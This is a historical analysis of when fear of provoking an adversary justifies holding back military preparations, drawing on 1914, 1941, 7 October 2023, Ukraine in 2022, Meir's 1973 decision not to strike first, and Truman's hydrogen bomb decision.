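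Germany's war plan made the problem worse because it relied on defeating France before Russia could fully assemble its army, so a Russian head start threatened the whole plan. It also required German troops to seize the Belgian railroad junction at Liège by surprise, before the Belgians could prepare to defend it. Germany therefore could not easily mobilize and then wait for diplomacy.

Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage, so the belief that the first to move would win proved wrong. Jervis argues that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and could have done so without making each other less safe. The navies behaved much like this in 1914. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made it hard to attack a fleet in port, so each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

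Historians still dispute how much the mobilizations mattered. In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg emphasizes Russia's early, secret measures. The secrecy suggests that the Russians knew the risk, but the Germans discovered the measures. Moltke wrote on 28 July that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement.

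But Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables simply forced reluctant statesmen into war. No government had thought much about what a settlement would look like, and the military measures made them take negotiation seriously. On learning of Russia's partial mobilization, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sent a message to Vienna at 3 a.m. on 30 July demanding that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Preparations can convince an adversary that a state is not bluffing, or persuade it to fight now rather than later. Trachtenberg sees no way to know in advance which effect will be stronger.

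Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, thinks the order of the mobilizations is a distraction. He argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement because they expected Russia to become too strong. Russia and France, he argues, mobilized because they could see the war coming. Stephen Schuker takes a similar position. If they are right, Russian restraint would have left Russia less prepared without preventing the war. Bethmann's message to Vienna is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, although he sent it very late.

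Even the standard account of July 1914 gives limited support to fear of provocation. Germany was alarmed because a great power, Russia, was preparing to mobilize its whole army, which threatened a German war plan that would fail if delayed. It doesn't follow that alerting a few border garrisons would have had the same effect.

### Restraint toward an attacker who has decided

When the Germans invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, they had been preparing since December 1940 and did not expect a Soviet attack, so they were not acting out of a fear that Soviet restraint could have calmed.

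Provoking Germany could at most have changed the date of its attack, and Molotov claimed no more than that when he later defended Stalin. A few extra days help a country that uses them to prepare, but Stalin was holding the border troops back.

Israeli officials had a similar worry on the night of 6–7 October 2023, hours before Hamas attacked from Gaza. According to a timeline from an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, the agency reported at 1 a.m. that Hamas was making emergency preparations but did not seem to want an escalation (Michigan Public, 2025). The timeline also shows that at 3:03 a.m. the agency told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating networks of cellphones, a possible sign of an attack.

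The inquiry also found concern about miscalculation, according to Israel Hayom (2025), because Hamas might have been preparing for an Israeli strike after claiming responsibility for an attack in the West Bank. Israel National News reports that Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, adopted an approach that ruled out moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, so as not to provoke a response.

Documents revealed later showed that Hamas did fear an Israeli strike soon after the Jewish holidays. The officials were right about that, but Hamas was also about to attack. An adversary can fear an attack while planning its own, so evidence that it is afraid doesn't show that restraint will prevent an attack.

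Fear of provocation was only one cause of the weak response. Army investigators found at least five warning signs that night, and Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained them away. Halevi also had a procedure for protecting sensitive intelligence sources. In *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, Ilnai (2026) blames it for dulling the army's reaction. Protecting a source and avoiding provocation are both reasons to avoid a visible alert, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

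Some measures the army failed to take would not have threatened Hamas much. According to Israel National News, the head of Southern Command told the air force to raise the alert level of its air defenses and add a battery of Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, but the air force did neither. Fear of provocation can explain why no tanks moved that night, but it does not explain well why air defenses stayed at a lower alert.

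### Ukraine's other reasons for holding back

A government may play down a warning for reasons largely unrelated to fear of provocation. American and British intelligence warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine about three months in advance. Copple notes that Russia was setting up field hospitals near the border by 19 February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly played down the danger, and Ukraine ordered general mobilization only on 24 February, the day of the invasion.

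That summer, in The Washington Post's *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, Khurshudyan asked him about the warnings. Zelensky said that telling people to save money and store food would have cost the economy $7 billion a month from October 2021. He said Ukrainians would have fled, and a country already in chaos would have fallen within three days. He also complained that the warnings were vague and came without the weapons he had asked for. He did not say that preparing would have provoked Russia.

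Zelensky had an interest in defending his decision, and he could have had reasons that he left out. His figure for the economic damage is also doubtful, because it assumes that a public warning would have done about as much harm as the full-scale war, which was costing Ukraine $5 billion to $7 billion a month. The risk was real, though, since Ukrainians were already withdrawing large sums from their banks that winter as the media reported on the threat. Stars and Stripes (2022) describes an outpouring of criticism after the interview, including from people who said they would have made different plans had they known what was coming.

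His reasons would hold even if Russia had paid no attention to Ukraine's preparations. In the decision rule, economic damage is a cost of responding, and panic reduces how much preparation helps if the attack comes, but neither raises the chance of attack. His reasons are also mainly objections to alarming the public, so they don't apply to military measures that civilians wouldn't notice, although a general mobilization would have been impossible to hide.

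### Choosing a quieter response

A leader who worries about provoking an adversary can often choose a less threatening preparation instead of doing nothing. Preparations differ in how easily the adversary can see them and in how much they would help the leader's own country attack.

| Step | How visible it is | How much it helps an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing and hiding aircraft | Partly visible from the air | Very little, and it makes a surprise attack on the airfields less rewarding |
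| Alerting crews | Often hard to see, though radio traffic may reveal it | Little for air defense crews, more for bomber crews |
| Manning border fortifications | Visible from across the border | Little, unless the troops move beyond them |
| Calling up reserves | Very hard to hide on a large scale | A great deal, since the same troops can attack or defend |
| Striking first | Unmistakable | It is an attack |

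How threatening a step looks matters more than whether the country can keep it secret. Russia's measures in July 1914 were secret but threatening, and when the Germans discovered them, the secrecy made Russian assurances harder to believe. Spreading fighters among several airfields looks less threatening, even if someone photographs them. Stalin wrongly put secrecy first in 1941, when he allowed a secret call-up but did not let troops man the border fortifications.

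The ranking is approximate, because a country planning to strike first might also disperse its aircraft to protect them from retaliation. But forces that can survive an attack give their leaders less reason to act in haste. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted nuclear forces that would not have to "go off like a match" at the first alarm.

When a leader doesn't know what the adversary intends, a quieter step than mobilization is often better than doing nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frightened adversary has a 10 percent chance of attacking if the country does nothing, 12 percent if it disperses aircraft and alerts crews, and 40 percent if it mobilizes. A determined adversary has a 90 percent chance of attacking whatever the country does. An attack causes a loss of 100 if the country is unprepared, 70 if it has taken the quieter step, and 50 if it has mobilized.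 Leaving aside the cost of the steps themselves, the expected loss against a frightened adversary is 10 if the country does nothing, 8.4 if it takes the quieter step, and 20 if it mobilizes. Against a determined adversary, the expected losses are 90, 63 and 45.

| Adversary | Do nothing | Disperse and alert | Mobilize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 10 | 8.4 | 20 |
| Determined | 90 | 63 | 45 |

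With these figures, the quieter step is better than doing nothing, whether the adversary is determined or frightened. Mobilizing becomes the best choice once the chance that the adversary is determined passes about 39 percent. Doing nothing could be best if even the quieter step were provocative. Against a frightened adversary, that step would have to raise the chance of attack above about 14 percent to do more harm than good.

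### When the fear is sound

Fear of provocation justifies holding back from a particular step under fairly demanding conditions:

- **The adversary has probably not decided to attack.** A leader can test this by offering reassurance and watching the reply. During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States, which gave Kennedy less reason to strike first. An adversary that is merely frightened should welcome such a message. Berlin's failure to take up the TASS statement of June 1941 was therefore a bad sign.
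- **The adversary would notice the step and could reasonably see it as preparation for an attack.** General mobilization usually qualifies. Readying air defenses usually does not, unless the adversary thinks they are meant to protect a country that is about to strike.
- **The adversary believes that waiting would be very costly.** Germany's war plan in 1914 met this condition. A state with strong defenses, or forces that can survive a first blow, can afford to wait and see what its neighbor is doing.
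- **No quieter step would give enough protection, and the country can afford to wait.** A country with a large standing army can put some units on alert and leave its reservists at home. One that depends on reservists for most of its strength has fewer ways to prepare quietly, and if they take days to assemble, waiting may cost it more than the provocation would.

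## Why did Israel mobilize but not strike first in October 1973?

In 1973 Israel depended on reservists, and a small regular force was meant to hold the borders until they arrived. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel had attacked first and taken the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Early on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that both countries would attack that day. She approved a large call-up of reserves but refused a preemptive strike because she did not want to risk losing American weapons and diplomatic help.

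### The day before

Israeli military intelligence had rated war unlikely for months. On 4 October, Israel learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers in Egypt and Syria (Burr, 2003, *The October War and U.S. Policy*). Reconnaissance flights found more guns along the Suez Canal, and a well-placed source told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria might attack together. On 5 October, military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low".

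Meir and her advisers had begun to think that war was possible, perhaps even on Yom Kippur. They did not call up the reserves because, according to *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), they trusted the regular forces to handle any attack until reservists could join them.

Meir also sent a message to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state. She wrote that Egypt and Syria either feared an Israeli attack or were planning to attack, and asked him to tell the Arab governments and the Soviets that Israel had no intention of attacking but would respond with great force if Egypt or Syria did. Kissinger apparently did not see the message until the next morning. It could have reassured Egypt and Syria if they had only been afraid, but they had chosen 6 October as the date for their attack more than three weeks earlier, according to Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*.

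### Marwan's warning and the meeting at 8:05

The decisive warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a spy for the Mossad. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, had gone to London to meet him. At 3:50 a.m. Meir's military secretary woke her with Zamir's message that the attack would come that evening. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records her reply as "I knew that this would happen". Zamir's full report followed a few hours later, with details of the Egyptian plan. Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99 percent, leaving 1 percent in case the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, changed his mind at the last minute.

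Kipnis reports that at 5:40 a.m. General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, asked for permission to bomb either airfields in Egypt and Syria, or airfields in Syria and missiles in Egypt. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, said no.

The two men argued the matter again in front of Meir at a meeting that began at 8:05. According to minutes published in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Dayan wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 reservists, for the air force and two armored divisions, one for the Golan and one for Sinai. The army could call up more during the night if needed. He worried that if Israel mobilized everyone before a shot had been fired, other countries would immediately call it the aggressor.

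Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 people. He argued that this would do about as much diplomatic damage as calling up 70,000, and that it might even help, because Egypt and Syria would see that they had lost the advantage of surprise. He accepted that critics would say Israel had mobilized to start a war, but he thought they would say so anyway, and he preferred to be blamed and win.

Elazar said the air force could destroy the Syrian air force at noon and then attack Syria's antiaircraft missiles, which would give Israel a "huge advantage and save many lives". Dayan would not allow a strike even five minutes before the Arab attack. He had told Elazar not to fly patrols over the border that day, so that it would be clear who had started the war. He was willing to attack Syria if Egypt opened fire first, whether or not the Syrians had joined in.

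Meir first favored a gradual call-up, then accepted Elazar's view, saying that if war came, Israel had to be in the best possible position. Accounts of the order differ. Ynet reports that Dayan ended the discussion by saying Elazar should call up the entire reserve, while Burr gives a figure of 100,000 troops. Meir found a first strike tempting, but said that this was not 1967 and that other countries would not believe Israel. She formally postponed the decision on whether to strike.

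### The promise to Keating

Elazar had not insisted on an immediate answer about the strike. He pointed out that Israel still had four hours to talk to the Americans, who might agree by noon that an attack was certain. Israel might then be able to act.

Meir gave up that possibility at 10:15, when she met Kenneth Keating, the American ambassador. When he asked her directly whether Israel would strike first, she promised that it would not, "although it would make the situation much easier for us". She also played down the mobilization. In *Arab-Israel Tensions*, a memo written for the White House that day, Quandt reports her saying that Israel had called up "some reserves" as a precaution but had not ordered a general mobilization.

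The cabinet met at noon. Dayan told the ministers to expect war at 6 p.m., and Meir explained why she had ruled out striking first. The sirens sounded at 2 p.m., just after she had said that the attack might come earlier than expected, at about 4 p.m.

### A choice about cost

By the time Meir decided against the strike, she believed the warning. Elazar and Dayan did too, or they would have had little reason to call up tens of thousands of people on the holiest day of the year. Only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, openly doubted it at the morning meeting. He agreed that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack, but he believed they knew they would lose, and he thought Sadat might still back down.

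The others also had some doubt. Mosaic's *Israel Won the Yom Kippur War Because Golda Dug In Her Orthopedic Heels* (2023) notes that the Arabs might have been bluffing, and that Dayan scoffed at having heard similar warnings in other months. One of those had come from Marwan, who wrongly predicted an attack that May. But Dayan's objection did not depend on this doubt, because he believed the Americans would not let Israel attack first even if they were completely certain that war was coming.

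An attack was almost certain whatever Israel did, so fear of provoking one was no longer much of a reason to hold back. Israel's leaders still had to weigh the damage a first strike could prevent against the blame it would bring.

### Why American opinion mattered so much

Meir had seen Israel go to war without American consent in 1956, when it invaded Sinai together with Britain and France. As foreign minister, she then led the diplomatic struggle that ended in a reluctant Israeli withdrawal. Tsoref writes in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that she was determined not to repeat the experience. Levi Eshkol, the prime minister in 1967, struck first only after receiving hesitant American consent.

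Israel's conquests in 1967 also made another first strike harder to justify. Before that war, Israel was a small country with borders close to its cities, and its neighbors were openly threatening it. By 1973 Israeli troops were on the Suez Canal, far from any Israeli town. Meir and Dayan thought the world would no longer accept that Israel had to strike first to survive.

In December 1972, Kissinger had also advised Yitzhak Rabin, then the Israeli ambassador in Washington, that Israel must not break the ceasefire even if it learned that Egypt intended to restart the war. Kipnis cites a dispatch from Rabin dated 1 December. Elazar took the opposite position that same day. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, he told Meir that if Egypt and Syria were about to attack together, Israel would have to act against Syria before they began.

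Kissinger gave similar advice to Simcha Dinitz, Rabin's successor. On 7 October 1973 Dinitz told Kissinger that when a minister objected to the decision not to strike, Meir had replied that Israel was also fighting to keep its friends, "that is, one friend", and that she had not forgotten Kissinger's advice. Dinitz was asking Kissinger for weapons at the time, so he had a reason to stress that Israel had followed this advice. But Israeli records from the previous day also show Meir citing the political difficulties of a strike to explain her decision, so Dinitz probably did not invent her reasoning.

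Washington was not convinced on the morning of 6 October that an attack was coming, which would have made an Israeli strike especially hard to justify. Quandt wrote that American intelligence saw no signs of imminent war and leaned toward explaining the Soviet evacuation as the result of a crisis between Moscow and its Arab allies. In a later book, quoted in the notes to Quandt's memo, Kissinger recalled being "more than half convinced" that Egypt and Syria had misunderstood Israel's intentions. According to *Twenty Days in October* (Kalb and Kalb, 1974), he even suspected that Israel's assurances were meant to lull the Arabs before an Israeli attack. An Israeli strike on Syrian airfields at noon would have seemed to confirm that suspicion.

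Dan Reiter's 1995 study *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* suggests that Israel's restraint was normal. Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack in 1967. He argues that such wars are rare partly because leaders who expect to be attacked may still accept the first blow to avoid looking like the aggressor. A count of wars cannot show how often this happened, because leaders also fail to strike when they don't see an attack coming or can't prepare in time. Israel in 1973 is better evidence for Reiter's political explanation, because the minutes show that leaders expected an attack and gave the likely blame as their reason for waiting.

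### What Kissinger said about American aid

It is well documented that Kissinger told Israel not to strike first, but much less clear that he threatened to withhold aid if it did.

| Remark attributed to Kissinger | Where it comes from | How well sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Israel must not break the ceasefire even if it knows Egypt plans to (December 1972) | Rabin's dispatch, cited by Kipnis | Well, since Rabin reported it at the time |
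| "whatever happens, don't be the one that strikes first" (before the war) | American record of his meeting with Dinitz on 7 October, summarized by Burr | Fairly well, since Dinitz repeated the advice to Kissinger himself |
| There must be no preemptive strike (6 October) | His own report to President Richard Nixon | Very well |
| If Israel struck first, the United States would feel no moral obligation to help (6 October) | Kalb and Kalb, in a magazine article eight months later | Poorly, since they paraphrase and name no source |
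| Israel would not have received "so much as a nail" | Popular accounts of the war | Poorly, since it often appears without a date or a document |

In *Report to the President*, Kissinger (1973) describes calling Mordechai Shalev, who was running the Israeli embassy while Dinitz was away, to insist on restraint. He does not mention a threat about aid. The Kalb brothers' article also gets an important fact wrong by having Meir refuse to call up the reserves. This does not prove that the brothers invented the threat, but it is a reason for caution.

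According to the Israel State Archives' account, Kissinger had advised Rabin and Dinitz that Israel should never be accused of starting a war, which would leave it in a very uncomfortable position over American help. This is a paraphrase, so it is hard to tell whether Kissinger mentioned aid or Meir drew that conclusion herself, as she could have done without an explicit threat.

Kissinger's warnings on 6 October cannot have caused Meir's decision. An aide woke him with Keating's message at about 6 a.m. in New York, which was noon in Israel, nearly two hours after Meir had made her promise. He then called Shalev twice, the second time to say that he had passed Israel's promise to the Soviets and Egyptians and that the United States was now committed to it. If Kissinger influenced her, it was through his earlier advice. According to Kipnis, Kissinger later denied having demanded that Israel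 not strike first, but the documents contradict him.

### What a strike could have achieved

By the 8:05 meeting, Elazar was concentrating on Syria. He wanted to destroy its air force on the ground and then its antiaircraft missiles, so that Israeli planes could attack the Syrian army freely. Destroying the missiles mattered more, because otherwise Israeli pilots would still have had to fly through missile fire to attack Syrian tanks.

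Elazar probably did not have enough time for a first strike. In the English version of the minutes, he says that the air force needed another 30 hours to destroy the missiles, but also that it would be free to operate over the Syrian army by 5 p.m. Thirty may be a mistake for three, which would fit his timetable. Even three hours may have been optimistic, since Kipnis writes that the army's defensive plans gave the air force two days to deal with the missiles and airfields. The weather was also unfavorable, according to Mosaic.

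The Arab attack came at 2 p.m., not in the early evening as Marwan had said. Planes that struck at noon could have damaged Syrian airfields and perhaps begun attacking the missiles. They would then have had to turn back to defend the Golan against 35,000 Syrian soldiers and 800 tanks. If Dayan had agreed at 5:40 a.m. to strike first, the air force might have had several more hours, though it would still have needed time to prepare.

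A strike on Syria would have left the Egyptian army intact. About 100,000 Egyptian soldiers and 1,000 tanks took part in the attack across the canal. Dinitz told Kissinger that by 9 October Israel had lost more than 400 tanks to the Egyptians and 100 to the Syrians. Elazar was probably right that a strike would have saved lives in the north, but it would not have prevented most of the tank losses that made Israel desperate for American supplies.

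Calling up the reserves on 5 October might have helped more than bombing Syria at noon on the 6th. The mobilization was disorganized and took several days. On 7 October the Syrians broke through thinly held lines in the central and southern Golan and came close to the bridges over the Jordan River. Even one extra day would have let Israel put more tanks in their way. A call-up was also much easier to explain to Washington than an air raid.

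### Would the American airlift have followed?

Meir's restraint did not bring American weapons quickly. Israel asked for planes, tanks and ammunition from the start of the war, but American officials expected it to win soon without them. They also feared damaging relations with the Arab states, and oil companies were lobbying against aid to Israel. Nixon agreed to the supplies Israel wanted, on the condition that the American role stayed hidden. According to Not Even Past's *October 1973 Nixon's Decision to Resupply Israel*, Israel was to collect the supplies from a base in Virginia. The Kalb brothers write that Israel had to paint over the Star of David on its planes' tails.

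On 9 October Kissinger told Dinitz that the United States would replace all of Israel's lost aircraft and tanks. But the Defense Department raised obstacles, and Kissinger opposed sending planes while the fighting continued. By 12 October Meir's office suspected the Pentagon of sabotage, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*. The airlift got under way on 13 and 14 October and delivered more than 22,000 tons of equipment over the following month.

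Tsoref attributes the change to the failure to arrange a ceasefire and to the large Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria, which Washington felt it had to answer. These reasons had little to do with who had fired first. On the evening of 6 October, Kissinger had told a Chinese diplomat that his main aim was to keep the Soviets from dominating the Middle East. He would have had the same aim if Israel had struck first, which is the best reason to think that American supplies would have come eventually anyway.

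But they would probably have come later, and perhaps in smaller quantities. The officials who delayed aid even though Israel had plainly been attacked would have had a far better argument for delay if Israel had struck first. The Arab threat to cut off oil would also have carried more weight. By 12 October Elazar was reporting that the air force might soon have too few planes to do its job, so another week's delay could have been serious.

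It is open to dispute how short of weapons Israel was. Tsoref cites the historian David Tal, who argues that when Israel asked for American weapons, it was not short of them and was requesting what it would need in a longer war. The Israeli army defeated a major Egyptian attack on 14 October, before much American equipment could have reached the front, and began crossing the Suez Canal the next day. But Israel's leaders may have been more willing to use up what they had because they expected new supplies.

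Restraint helped Israel sooner at the United Nations. Israel did not want the Security Council to order a ceasefire while Egyptian and Syrian troops held the ground they had just taken. On 6 October Kissinger assured Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, that he would not rush to the Council. That night the Israeli government reminded Kissinger that it had held back "for political reasons" he knew about. Gratitude was not Kissinger's only motive, since he also expected Israel to recover quickly. But he would have found it harder to delay a ceasefire for a country that had started the war.

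Elazar had predicted that Israel would be called the aggressor whatever it did, and he was partly right, because Egypt claimed that Israel had started the fighting with a naval attack. The Kalb brothers report that a few people at the Pentagon initially believed this, but by evening senior American officials had concluded that Egypt and Syria attacked first. Kissinger had doubted the story at once because he was sure Israel would have started a war from the air. If Israel had bombed Syria that day, it could not have refuted the charge so easily.

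Whether a strike made sense depended heavily on how the United States would react. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike would have reduced Israel's losses by 20 units and that losing American support would have increased them by 60. Striking would then have been worthwhile only if it raised the chance of losing that support by less than one third. The actual benefit may have been smaller than 20, since Israel had only two hours to carry out the strike and the missiles were likely to survive. The case for striking would have been much stronger if Israel had had a full day's warning and good weather, or if the American government had believed the attack was coming.

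### Meir's doubts

On the afternoon of 7 October, with both fronts in trouble, Meir said she regretted the decision not to strike first. She told her colleagues that if Israel were ever in such a situation again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start". According to Tsoref, this was the only time during the war that she expressed remorse about it. But according to the Israel State Archives' summary of her office's journal, she was tormented by uncertainty about the decision during the first days of the war, though she did not show it.

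She was speaking at the worst moment of the war, when she could see the harm done by waiting and did not yet know whether American help would come. Her regret shows that she had thought the choice was close, but it is not good evidence that she chose wrongly. At the same meeting she worried aloud about how little support Israel had in the world, which was why she had held back.

### An intelligence failure or a political decision?

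The choice on 6 October does not explain why Israel had waited until that morning to mobilize. After the war, a national commission headed by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, mainly blamed the army and its intelligence branch. Military intelligence had clung to the belief, which Israelis came to call the "conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had better air power and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. In April 1974 the commission recommended removing Elazar and Zeira from their posts, but it did not hold Meir or Dayan responsible.

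Kipnis, a historian and former air force pilot, argues that the failure was political. In February 1973 Sadat's adviser Hafez Ismail told Kissinger that Egypt might accept recognition of its sovereignty over Sinai while Israeli troops stayed at key points for a long time. Kissinger presented Israel with a plan for negotiations on that basis in March. Meir rejected it because she wanted to keep part of Sinai. In April she discussed reports of a coming war with Dayan and Israel Galili, a minister and close adviser. Galili pointed out that talks might prevent war. The three agreed to tell the government about the danger of war but not that negotiations might avoid it.

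In Kipnis's account, this policy constrained the army long before October. Meir had committed herself to Kissinger not to strike first. She and Dayan also wanted to avoid visible preparations, because a crisis would give Kissinger a reason to press his plan. In May Elazar told them that the army was preparing for a war the other side would start, and that he understood Israel could not strike first. Kipnis concludes that political orders, not bad intelligence, explain both the refusal to strike and the failure to mobilize earlier. Doran similarly argues in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* that earlier knowledge of the attack might not have changed Israel's actions much, because those actions rested on decisions made three years before.

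Daigle (2014), in *Review Essay on Yigal Kipnis. 1973*, raises the main objection. Kipnis traces Israeli policy to a secret understanding of December 1971, in which Nixon and Kissinger supposedly agreed to keep supplying aircraft and not to press Israel for a settlement. Daigle finds no mention of such an agreement in American records, and the only American record of the meeting is a patchy tape. In early 1973, Nixon was telling Kissinger that it was time to "squeeze the old woman", meaning Meir. Daigle thinks any such understanding existed only in Israeli minds. He blames the diplomatic stalemate more on Kissinger's own strategy than on Israeli pressure.

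This objection is less of a problem for Kipnis's explanation of 6 October, because Israeli leaders could act on an understanding that the Americans did not share, and Daigle accepts that they believed in it. Kissinger's advice not to strike first is separate from that understanding and is supported by much better evidence. But that evidence does not show that the advice was a binding commitment before 6 October. In Dinitz's account, Meir remembered it as advice. In May Dayan had also ordered the army to plan a first strike, which would have been odd if Israel had already promised never to make one.

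Kipnis is less persuasive about the reserves. Meir approved a large call-up within hours of Marwan's warning, before any fighting began and over Dayan's objection that it would make Israel look like the aggressor. According to the Israel State Archives, the telegram from London turned a "low probability" of war into near certainty and led to the mobilization. If politics alone had prevented an earlier call-up, one more piece of intelligence should not have made so much difference. Three days before the war, Meir had said she fully accepted Dayan's view that Egypt would prefer another round of diplomacy to fighting.

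Kipnis's claim that Meir and Dayan preferred war to negotiations is also doubtful. Shalom (2024) describes a government that was content with the status quo and feared that any war, even a victorious one, would lead the great powers to intervene. Leaders who thought this way had good reason to avoid both war and talks, and probably expected Israel's military strength to let them do so.

American analysts, who had no stake in keeping Sinai, also failed to see the war coming. In a military intelligence summary of 3 October, quoted by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, they dismissed the Egyptian and Syrian preparations as coincidental. But the Americans relied heavily on Israeli assessments. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, complained afterward that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". The American failure therefore does little to show whether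 an independent observer would have read the evidence differently, so it is a poor test of the two explanations.

Politics may still have contributed to the intelligence failure. Daigle suggests that confidence in American backing made Meir and Dayan more inclined to ignore signs of war. Taking those signs seriously in the summer of 1973 would have meant reconsidering the refusal to negotiate, which gave them a motive to believe the "conception". The Agranat Commission could not easily test this because it never saw the diaries kept in Meir's office.

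## What happened when fear of a rival's lead decided earlier weapons choices?

Stalin and Meir worried about how other governments would react to their preparations, while American leaders in the Cold War often worried that the Soviet Union would get ahead if the United States held back. This fear led President Harry Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and contributed to a buildup of long-range missiles a decade later. In 1969 President Richard Nixon set this fear aside and gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

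### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged the United States to respond with an intensive effort to develop the "Super", a bomb that would use a fission explosion to set off fusion in forms of hydrogen. Nobody yet knew how to build one. The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

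The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October. Eight of its nine members had attended, and none would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb, although they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They saw no limit to the bomb's power except what a plane or ship could carry. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, including more atomic weapons for battlefield use and a test of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

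They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super, which they said "might become a weapon of genocide". They doubted that an American program would deter a Soviet one. They also argued that if the Soviets used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs.

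Their figures support this. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. Several smaller bombs can therefore do the damage of one far more powerful bomb.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi condemned the Super more harshly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a less absolute policy, in which the president would declare it wrong to begin developing the weapon and invite other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and could retaliate with its atomic bombs if anyone used a Super.

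### "Can the Russians do it?"

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed the Super. But in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss argued that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and so should not unilaterally renounce a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) concluded that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

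Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead Moscow to hold back. Bundy finds that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for hoping it would. By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense.

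On 31 January, the three advisers brought Truman their recommendation to go ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

That day Truman (1950) directed Lilienthal to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). The public announcement, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, was more low-key and referred to continuing work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

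Truman had asked what the Soviets could do, and his advisers could answer from their knowledge of physics and the first Soviet atomic bomb, but they could not have told him what the Soviets were actually doing. Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program until a Soviet test in August 1953.

### The tests on both sides

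| Date | Country | What it tested | Energy released, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", a two-stage device weighing about 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb with no fusion fuel | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", a single-stage bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel | 400 kilotons |
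| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a two-stage design that a plane could carry | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb, dropped from a plane | 1.6 megatons |

A single-stage bomb is limited in size because it relies on chemical explosives to compress its fuel. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate fusion charge, which designers can make almost as large as they like. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the two-stage design for the United States in 1951.

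The Soviet Union was nine months or three years behind the United States in developing the hydrogen bomb, depending on whether its 1953 bomb counts as one. Strauss counted it and thought Truman had decided to develop the weapon just in time. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats the Soviet test of 1955 as the proper match for the American Mike test and rejects the idea of a close race.

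### York's case for waiting

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* that the United States could safely have followed Oppenheimer's advice. He makes the case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by imagining that the United States held back in 1950 and the Soviets did not. In that scenario, American scientists would still have worked on boosting and larger atomic bombs, so they would not have started from nothing if they had to change course.

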